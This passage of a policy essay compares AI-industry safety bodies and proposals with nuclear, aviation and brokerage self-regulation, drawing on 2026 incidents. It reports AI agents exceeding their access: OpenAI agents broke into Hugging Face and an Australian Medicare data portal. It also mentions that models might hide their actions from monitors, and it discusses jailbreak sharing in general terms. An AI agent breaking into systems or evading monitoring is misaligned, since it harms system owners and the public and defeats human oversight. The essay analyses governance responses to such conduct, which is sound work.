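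Yasuda says that China's exported food is much safer than food for the domestic market, partly because few firms have export licences and partly because Japanese inspectors often supervise the farms that supply them. Chinese regulators are no more independent when they oversee exports, so much of the difference seems to come from foreign buyers who can check the product on the spot and refuse it. Chinese airlines with foreign partners were in a similar position to food exporters. Nuclear plants sold their electricity to customers at home, so WANO's influence on them is harder to explain by commercial pressure alone.

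### The China Eastern crash

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 fell from 29,000 feet into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. China has still not published a final report. The first official evidence about the cause came from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had helped to recover the plane's recordings. The NTSB released its 2022 report on 1 May 2026 after a freedom of information request, as The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* reported.

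The flight data recorder from the China Eastern plane that crashed in 2022 shows that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position while the plane was cruising. *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026) reports that a pilot has to pull such a switch up before moving it, and that nothing in the data suggests anyone tried to restart the engines. An Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal adds that the data point to a struggle in the cockpit.

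This makes a double engine failure unlikely but does not prove what happened. The recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet and missed the end of the flight. An aviation expert quoted in sofokleous10.gr's *Νέα δεδομένα για τη συντριβή Boeing 737 στην Κίνα* (2026) cautioned that the data cannot establish intent or identify who was responsible. The CAAC has previously rejected suggestions of a deliberate act. Three pilots were in the cockpit, and the audio of their voices might show what happened. The NTSB recovered that audio, gave it to the Chinese authorities and kept no copy.

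If a pilot did bring the aircraft down on purpose, the crash is little evidence of the quality of Chinese maintenance or training, and IOSA's auditors could hardly have foreseen it. The crash is a better test of China's openness. *Pilots Shut Off Both Engines Before China Eastern 737 Crash*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, points out that international standards call for a final report as soon as possible, and for an interim statement every year if it takes longer than 12 months. By the blog's account, China had issued no update for more than two years. The authorities had refused requests for information, saying disclosure could endanger national security or social stability.

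Some other countries also publish accident reports late or not at all. But this was China's deadliest air disaster in decades, and airlines elsewhere could use the findings to decide, for instance, whether to change how they look after pilots' mental health. Although IATA can require a registered airline to report an accident, it cannot make the Chinese government publish the cockpit recording.

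## Safety bodies the AI industry has formed or proposed

Six large American companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that works on AI safety. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was planning a second body with Anthropic and Google to set standards for testing the most powerful models. Developers have also made voluntary commitments to governments, including an accord that six companies signed at the White House that month. So far none of these arrangements involves staff from one developer inspecting another, a practice that INPO and WANO use in nuclear power.

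### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record of working on safety, which includes publishing its guidelines for assessing risks and having a review process that can delay or suspend a model. It must also commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

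The Frontier Model Forum's safety condition for membership makes it more like a certification club than a reputation collective. A developer that neglected safety could not join, even though members have most reason to fear an accident at such a developer. By contrast, WANO's planners invited China four years before the country's first nuclear plant started up. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists the same six members, which do not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

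The annual report also names a representative of each company. Several work on policy or public affairs, and none is a chief executive. The chief executives on INPO's board can order repairs, and they have to face one another when a plant gets a bad grade. A head of public affairs can agree to a statement of good practice but probably cannot delay a model's release.

The Forum's most practical work is helping its members warn one another. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement that covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

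- Vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats, such as a group that is trying to break into a company's models or tamper with them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

Suppose researchers at one company find a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. It may well work on other companies' models too, because developers train them in similar ways. Under the agreement, the company can share the jailbreak with the other five, which can test their own models and block it before it spreads.

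By February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum does not say how many reports members have exchanged. It also keeps the full agreement private, which makes it hard to find out whether or how the Forum enforces it, as an online commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

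The scheme is more like banks warning one another about hackers than like WANO's event reports. WANO wants plants to report their own mistakes, including those that almost caused an accident. None of the Frontier Model Forum's three categories clearly covers a company that set up a test badly or ignored a warning from its staff. An issue brief the Forum published in May 2026 treats incident reporting as a separate, more formal process. Nobody appears to visit members to check whether they have acted on what they learned.

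Only members can take part for now, though the Forum intends to try sharing information with other frontier developers. This would partly make up for its strict entry conditions.

The Frontier Model Forum also publishes guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, securing AI agents and using outside assessors. Some of these could become the AI industry's counterpart to INPO's performance objectives. But utilities know that INPO's reviewers will measure them against those objectives within a year or two, whereas developers can read the Forum's guidance without changing their practices.

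### Promises to governments

More companies have made safety promises to governments than have joined the Forum. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories include Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this.

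Under the promise not to proceed, each company decides for itself what is intolerable. One company could keep the promise by stopping when a model gives a novice any real help with a biological weapon, and another by stopping only when the model could guide the novice through the whole process. The commitments also don't provide for an inspector to check whether a company has followed its own framework, or for a penalty if it hasn't.

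In November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which goes slightly further than earlier promises. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

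In December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch of principles that King Charles III had promoted. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles make developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but were not designed to shape future regulation.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

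In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would do the same, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies would be a big change from current practice. Outside testers now get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They may see a finished model without learning how the company decided it was safe. An evaluator inside the company could read the company's own test results and hear what its engineers were worried about.

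An evaluator inside the company could also raise problems earlier. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. Several of the year's worst incidents happened in training or testing, so an inspection just before release would have come too late.

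In nuclear power, the nearest parallel to embedded evaluators is the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plants full time. However, they are government employees, and the utility cannot dismiss them. The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom were more like embedded evaluators, because the utility had hired them. Their warnings had no effect until the engineers went to the NRC.

Embedded evaluators could easily end up in the same position. If they are allowed to report only to the company, a chief executive who wants to release a model can overrule them without anyone outside knowing. They would have much more influence if they could also report to a regulator or an association of developers, and if the company could not end their contract for doing so.

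### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The industry's most ambitious plan began on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed an American body to test the most powerful models before their release. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days in advance, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, developers would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States.

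Hassabis wanted the industry to provide most of the money, arguing that the body would need to attract excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they had wanted a federal agency to supervise the body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

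The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for three things:

- how developers test models before release
- how they report safety incidents
- how outside auditors qualify for certification

Common tests would let outsiders compare developers' results. Incident reports would cover the mistakes that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement seems to leave out. Certifying auditors could stop developers from hiring ones who know little about AI or who will approve anything.

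The companies have not said what the Authority would do to a developer that failed a test or hid an incident. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and they do not appear to have done so by early December.

### FINRA, the model for the plan

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Like INPO, FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but it has far more power over them. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it.

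Suppose a broker puts a retired client's savings into risky shares to earn commissions. FINRA's staff can demand the firm's records and question the broker. A disciplinary panel can fine the broker, suspend them or bar them from working for any member firm, which in practice ends their career. FINRA publishes the result, so future clients can look it up. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a court.

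The SEC also has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, which limits FINRA's ability to favour its larger members but does not remove the temptation. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry representatives. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that even the public governors can gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

Hassabis's sequence, in which a voluntary scheme later becomes compulsory, has a precedent in FINRA's own history. Congress authorised self-regulating associations of brokers in 1938, and FINRA's forerunner registered the following year. Firms could stay out, but members could deny them the discounts that members gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. The scheme therefore had legal support even while membership was voluntary.

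The reported plan for AI leaves out this legal support. If the Authority told Google to delay a model, Google could refuse, or leave the Authority, and still sell it, whereas a brokerage firm that left FINRA would have to stop doing business with the public. Without compulsory membership, fines or a public supervisor, the Authority would share little with FINRA beyond industry funding and written standards. It might still work if its members cared enough about one another's safety, but then INPO, whose members let their rivals inspect them, would be a better example to follow than FINRA.

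FINRA can miss wrongdoing despite its powers. Its examiners visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that was largely outside FINRA's authority. The SEC, which did oversee that business, missed the fraud too.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. It is only 308 words long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

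1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into computer systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

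The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary and does not create a common auditor or testing method.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the administration's AI task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December members of the task force met the signatories, and the White House announced a timetable. A Reuters report, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, gives these deadlines:

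| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

When IATA made its safety audit compulsory, it set deadlines for hiring an auditor, completing the audit and correcting every fault. The White House's timetable covers only the hiring. A board committee meeting in late January may review the work of an auditor who started a month earlier. IATA's experience suggests that the deadlines the White House left out are the harder ones to meet, since many airlines took longer to correct their faults than to find them.

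Each AI company also hires its own auditor, as airlines used to, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The Standards Authority could reduce this incentive by certifying auditors and withdrawing certification from those that are too lenient. IATA eventually went further and took over the audits.

### How the AI bodies compare with INPO, WANO and IATA

| | Members | Inspection | Comparison of members | Penalty | Public supervisor |
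|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | All US nuclear operators | Peer review | Grades that chief executives see | Higher insurance costs, or suspension | None, but the NRC regulates its members |
| WANO | All commercial nuclear operators | Peer review | Private scores and shared indicators | Pressure from other members | None, but national regulators oversee its members |
| IATA | Over 370 airlines | Audit every two years | Public list of airlines that pass | Loss of membership | None, but national regulators oversee its members |
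| FINRA | Nearly all US brokerage firms that serve the public | Examination by its own staff | Public disciplinary records | Fines, suspensions and bars | SEC |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six US companies | None | None published | None published | None |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | None | None | None | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outsiders with employee-like access | None announced | None announced | None announced |
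| White House accord | Six US companies | Auditor that each company hires | None | None | A task force follows progress but has no stated power to punish |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Probably by certified auditors | Not announced | Not announced | None planned |

The AI bodies differ most from the older ones in not letting members compare results. Several involve some kind of inspection, but none would let the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI see how their companies' grades compare. INPO's meetings of chief executives depend on this kind of comparison. It would also be easier to add than most of the other missing features, because six chief executives can meet in one room without a new law.

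### Cartels and regulatory capture

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, has accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails, only who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere's later support for the Paris call is consistent with his objection, since governments took part and smaller developers could sign it.

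Gomez has a point, because safety rules can hurt small firms more than large ones even when nobody intends it. Suppose the Authority's tests cost each developer $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the tests, while a company with $200 million would spend 5%. The large company might therefore support a test that did little for safety.

The Authority could answer much of this objection by testing only the most capable models, charging fees according to revenue, and giving smaller developers and outsiders seats on the committee that writes the standards. WANO and IATA show that an association can include weak and small members and help them meet its standards. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep control, Gomez's suspicion will be harder to dismiss.

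David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a related accusation in October 2025. He said that Anthropic was spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that suit one company or industry. A purely voluntary Authority could not impose such rules, because developers could ignore it and still sell their models. The danger would increase if the government made the tests compulsory, as Hassabis proposed, but left the companies in charge of them. In FINRA's case, a public supervisor guards against this danger by approving the rules, but the three companies have given up that part of the model.

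The opposite criticism is that the bodies are too weak. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, said the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law". Several of the companies have themselves asked for binding rules, and the accord suggests that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. I think this criticism is currently stronger than the charge of capture, because no AI body can yet make a developer do anything.

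### Who pays the evaluators

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the investments they were selling, and the agencies gave high ratings to many investments that later collapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with AI companies paying for their own evaluation.

The comparison with rating agencies fits the White House accord better than the Standards Authority. Rating agencies competed for business, so a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another, but a single association has no competitor. INPO gave the Peach Bottom plant the lowest possible grade even though utilities fund INPO.

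The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that people with no industry funding define what counts as safe, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would keep the companies from buying an easier standard. The companies would still know much more than anyone else about how their models fail, so the people writing the standard would depend on them for information.

Two further problems have no real equivalent at FINRA. A body with early access to every leading American model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Governments in Europe and Asia may also not accept an American organisation funded by American companies as the judge of what is safe.

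### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. A promise by several developers to delay their next models could break that law, even if the delay made everyone safer. Amodei has acknowledged the problem and said the government would need to grant a narrow waiver. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and to improve them more slowly.

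The antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. Sharing information about a jailbreak does not restrict competition. The Frontier Model Forum has limited its agreement to such information and says it ensures antitrust compliance. A common safety test is harder to judge because it may delay some models or keep them off the market. An agreement on how fast to improve models carries the most legal risk, though it may also be what Amodei most wants.

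The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House accord could matter most as permission for the companies to work together, because the accord says they will meet regularly to set standards. White House permission would probably discourage the government's lawyers from suing the companies. Competitors and customers could still sue, because only Congress can change the law they would sue under.

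Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a standards body that notifies the government of its work can limit the antitrust damages it would have to pay. The protection does not cover the companies that take part, and to qualify, the body must be open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A Standards Authority that let Cohere help write the rules would therefore be in a better legal position than one run in private by three companies.

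## Whether the conditions that made industry bodies work hold for AI

An AI association with well-written rules could still fail if the AI industry differs too much from nuclear power and aviation. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, treat the two industries as similar enough to AI to learn from. They draw four lessons from each and use them to make five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary initiatives can apply AI firms' own expertise and resources to new risks. But they call consortia key to safety in both industries, which the accident figures cannot establish, and they wrote before the incidents of 2026.

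Two academics have since argued for the nuclear model in the press. David Victor, who advises INPO, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the big AI firms will have to build an oversight consortium themselves. Akhil Bhardwaj studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he argues that the largest AI firms are now hostages of one another, as Bill Lee said of the utilities after Three Mile Island.

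Their argument depends on six premises:

1. An accident at one developer harms the others.
2. Developers can let outsiders examine their work without giving away what they compete on.
3. An association can identify and enrol every developer whose accident would matter.
4. Developers agree on how to measure safe performance.
5. Small failures give warning before large ones.
6. A government will act against a developer that ignores the association.

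If the first premise is false, developers have little reason to form an association. If one of the others is false, they can still form one, but it will not be able to do everything that INPO or IATA does.

### What the 2026 incidents did to the industry's reputation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the agent did not reach sensitive personal data.

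Australia's response is the best evidence so far that one developer's failure can burden the others. On 10 November the government announced mandatory safeguards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties, including independent evaluation of models and rapid reporting of incidents. Google will have to comply even though the Medicare agent was not Google's. However, the six duties match the advice of a parliamentary committee that was also looking at issues such as copyright, so Australia might eventually have adopted similar rules without the breach.

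It is harder to tell whether the public blames all developers. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports global unease about advanced AI after hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that voters in the American midterm elections that month showed they were "unhappy about AI". But people also fear that AI will cause mass unemployment, and that fear would hurt the whole industry even if no agent had hacked anything. A better test would compare trust in each developer before and after July, as McGuire and colleagues did with oil brands after Deepwater Horizon.

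Investors were still willing to back the industry. Anthropic sold shares to the public in mid-November in the largest initial offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The incidents may still have done harm, since investors might have paid even more without them. Researchers can now study how Anthropic's share price moves when a competitor has an accident, much as Barnett and King did with chemical companies. Google's and Microsoft's shares are less useful for this because their other businesses would hide a small effect.

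There is also some evidence that a developer's good reputation can benefit that developer alone, rather than the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that many recruits chose the company because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This would suit a certification club better than a reputation collective. However, Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, and job-seeking engineers know far more about the differences between developers than most voters do.

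AI developers also put competitive pressure on one another in a way that utilities did not. A utility in Illinois that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to one in Pennsylvania. Bhardwaj warns in Live Science that if one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An AI developer therefore has a reason to be less careful itself, as well as a reason to want its competitors to be careful.

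Fear of a shared disaster may not yet be strong enough to outweigh this. Victor doubts any incident so far would inspire a serious system of self-regulation. For comparison, Live Science reports American support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

### Letting rivals look inside

When INPO began, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so a reviewer from another company could do little harm with what they learned. Airlines compete for customers, but The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) gives "putting safety out of bounds for competition" as one reason flying became safer. An airline cannot win many passengers by learning how a rival trains its pilots to deal with volcanic ash.

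AI developers find it harder to separate safety from the product. Suppose a Google engineer reviews how Anthropic trains its models to obey restrictions. The same training may also make the models better at following customers' instructions, so the engineer could take a very valuable idea back to Google. Even learning what an unreleased model can do would help a competitor decide what to build next.

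Developers already seem reluctant to show outsiders everything. Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies are not giving the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If this one commentator is right, staff from a competing developer would probably see even less.

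Victor expects the same difficulty, since few firms will want to lend key employees or risk losing their intellectual property. He suggests that the association hire its own engineers and pay them well, and he thinks enough top engineers are worried about AI to fill the posts. This would protect secrets better than INPO's system of borrowed staff, but the reviewers' knowledge would gradually go out of date. A maintenance manager who left a nuclear plant five years ago still knows most of what matters there, while an AI engineer who left a developer that long ago would know little about how it trains models today.

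Government evaluators would need the same scarce people. Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of his government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" Victor thinks reviewers who do not know what to look for can be worse than having no reviewers.

Reviewers could still learn a lot without seeing how a company trains its models. At Peach Bottom, INPO's main finding was that managers did too little to supervise their staff. A reviewer at an AI company could ask similar questions:

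- When monitoring software flags an agent's behaviour, does anyone look at the alert?
- Can the person on duty stop a training run at night without permission from an executive?
- Did the company fix the problems that its last outside test found?
- Has a manager ever delayed a release because of a safety team's objections?

None of the answers would help a competitor build a better model, but they would help with a problem that OpenAI describes in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The company says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a real competitive cost.

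Helping a weak member is more awkward than inspecting one. INPO can send an expert to a struggling plant because a more reliable plant does not take business from its neighbours. If Anthropic helped a weaker developer monitor its agents, that developer might release more powerful agents sooner. Anthropic could benefit from the lower risk of an accident but lose customers to that developer. An association could limit help to subjects such as protecting models from theft, where the member receiving help gains less of a commercial advantage.

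Competition law is another obstacle. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would create a narrow exemption for AI developers that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The exemption would cover a warning about hackers, but it might not cover a peer review and would certainly not cover an agreement to slow AI development.

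### Open-weight models and new entrants

Governments license reactors and airlines, so WANO and IATA can easily identify the firms they ought to recruit. A reactor also takes years to build and is impossible to hide. AI has no comparable list of licence holders, but for now there are few frontier developers. Victor points out that a consortium of a few firms could control most of the frontier market. He would start with the big firms working in the United States and then expand. He also warns against waiting, because new firms with new risks may appear in the meantime.

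Which firms matter depends on how they release their models as well as on their size. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. An airline can ground its fleet if it discovers a dangerous fault, but a developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have copied. People who download the model can also remove its safeguards. An association could review a member's decision to release such a model, but neither the association nor the member could control how people used it afterwards. Bhardwaj concedes in Live Science that nuclear facilities are harder to hide than the files that make up a model.

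How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Suppose the gap is nine months. In January, the association's members discover that their newest models can help a novice make a biological weapon, and they all add safeguards. By October, anyone could download a model with the same ability and strip out its safeguards. The association would have given governments nine valuable months to prepare but would not have removed the danger.

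An association that also tried to cover small developers would meet an objection from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. He says Amodei's proposed rules would impose fixed costs that only big developers can absorb, and do not suit the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and customise. Both points can be true, because a company too small to afford an audit could still release a dangerous model.

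Even in nuclear power, several start-ups are reluctant to join INPO (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The companies that founded INPO had all just lived through Three Mile Island, an experience the start-ups lack. A nuclear start-up outside INPO still needs a licence from the NRC, whereas an AI start-up outside an industry association may have no federal regulator checking its models.

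Australia will soon have to decide what counts as frontier AI. Its announcement describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. The law firm Piper Alderman expects the legislation to need a more definite test, such as the computing power used in training, a model's abilities or the company's revenue. Any such test would need regular updating, since an ordinary model in a few years may be more capable than the best one today.

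### Measuring safe performance

Nuclear operators all count unplanned shutdowns in the same way, and a shutdown is hard to miss. AI evaluations have no equivalent measure yet. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than they do when testing a drug or certifying that an aircraft is fit to fly. It adds that AI's abilities change so quickly that what a pre-release audit needs to assess keeps shifting.

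OpenAI has proposed a common measure, perplexity, which it would use alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word before seeing it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

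OpenAI would use perplexity to decide when a developer must prove that its safeguards are sufficient. Before crossing the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. Perplexity is therefore more like a reactor's power output than its number of unplanned shutdowns. It indicates roughly how much harm a failure could do, but not how likely one is.

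Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers because their models divide text into different units, which changes the result. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this difficulty and says that perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. An association could address some of these problems by keeping a secret collection of text and testing every member's model on it.

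A closer counterpart to the shutdown count would be the number of times a developer's agents exceeded their instructions, adjusted for how much work the agents did. But a developer could score better by not looking for these cases. In the following invented example, two developers' agents do the same amount of work.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Times its agents exceeded their instructions | 100 | 200 |
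| Share that the developer detected | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents it reported | 80 | 20 |

Developer B's agents misbehave twice as often as Developer A's, but its reported figure is only a quarter as high. If the association ranked its members by these figures, Developer A could move up by switching off some of its monitoring. Before ranking members, the association would have to test how well each one detects misbehaviour, for example by planting simulated incidents and counting how many the member notices.

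The lack of a good numerical measure is less of an obstacle to peer review than to a public certificate. INPO based its grades largely on judgement, and chief executives still took them seriously. An AI association could begin with grades that experienced reviewers agree on, and add numerical measures as they become available. A public certificate like IATA's needs an agreed list of standards from the start.

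### Warnings from small failures

INPO and WANO study minor events because the same weakness may cause a major one later. The 2026 incidents were a similar warning for the AI industry. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct implications of the Medicare breach were minor but that similar incidents elsewhere could be more serious. Other developers could look for the same weakness in their own agents before an agent damages a hospital or a power grid.

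A warning can also come from research. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data in the coming decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that it led cryptographers to set up an emergency review group. They now have some time to look for a defence.

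The Medicare breach was less useful as a warning because the news spread slowly. The breach happened in June, but the notification came about three months later, in September, after the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI had detected the breach at once and told other developers, they would have had a few weeks to check their own agents before July.

Australia's rapid review of the incident recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time and explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, somewhat like the protection that NASA's reporting system gives pilots. But the review also suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. A company's lawyers might then advise it to say as little as possible. One way to reconcile the protection with the offence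 would be to protect only reports of unintentional mistakes, as the American system for pilots does.

Even perfect reporting would not reveal every danger. A nuclear plant may run the same reactor for decades, so its staff can learn from events 20 years ago. AI developers replace their models much faster, and a new model may fail in ways that the old one could not. OpenAI also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If a model could hide what it was doing, people might not notice any small incidents.

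Nuclear disasters have also happened without smaller failures first. At Fukushima Daiichi, the warning of a flood came from engineers' calculations rather than from earlier, smaller floods. An AI association that only collected incident reports could miss a comparable danger, so its members would also need to share research on what future models might do.

### The threat of government action

The American federal government has given developers little reason to fear it. Stanton reports that legislation has largely stalled and that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. In early December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement in the 11 weeks since Amodei first called for oversight. Victor suggests that the government can no longer intervene credibly, whoever is president.

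This could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Their victories made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. But the president can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

Governments supply part of the missing threat. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows larger penalties. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or up to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

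These laws can affect how a developer behaves everywhere if it does not want to maintain a separate model for each market. However, they may produce paperwork instead of safety. thezvi says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a different policy for its real decisions, and he doubts that a law requiring risk reports could stop a determined company from gaming the requirement. Visiting reviewers would be better able to find out whether staff follow the framework.

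Australia plans to go further than California by creating a regulator that can impose "significant penalties", though it had not published a draft law when it announced the plan. Because Australia is a small market, a developer that disliked the rules might stop offering its newest models there. Aviation suggests that threatening penalties works best when several countries do it together, because an airline can give up flights to one country more easily than flights to the whole EU.

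Some of the companies are now asking governments to threaten them. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains them:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they use internally as well as those they sell.
- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block any with unacceptable risks.
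- Evaluators inside the companies would have access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor.
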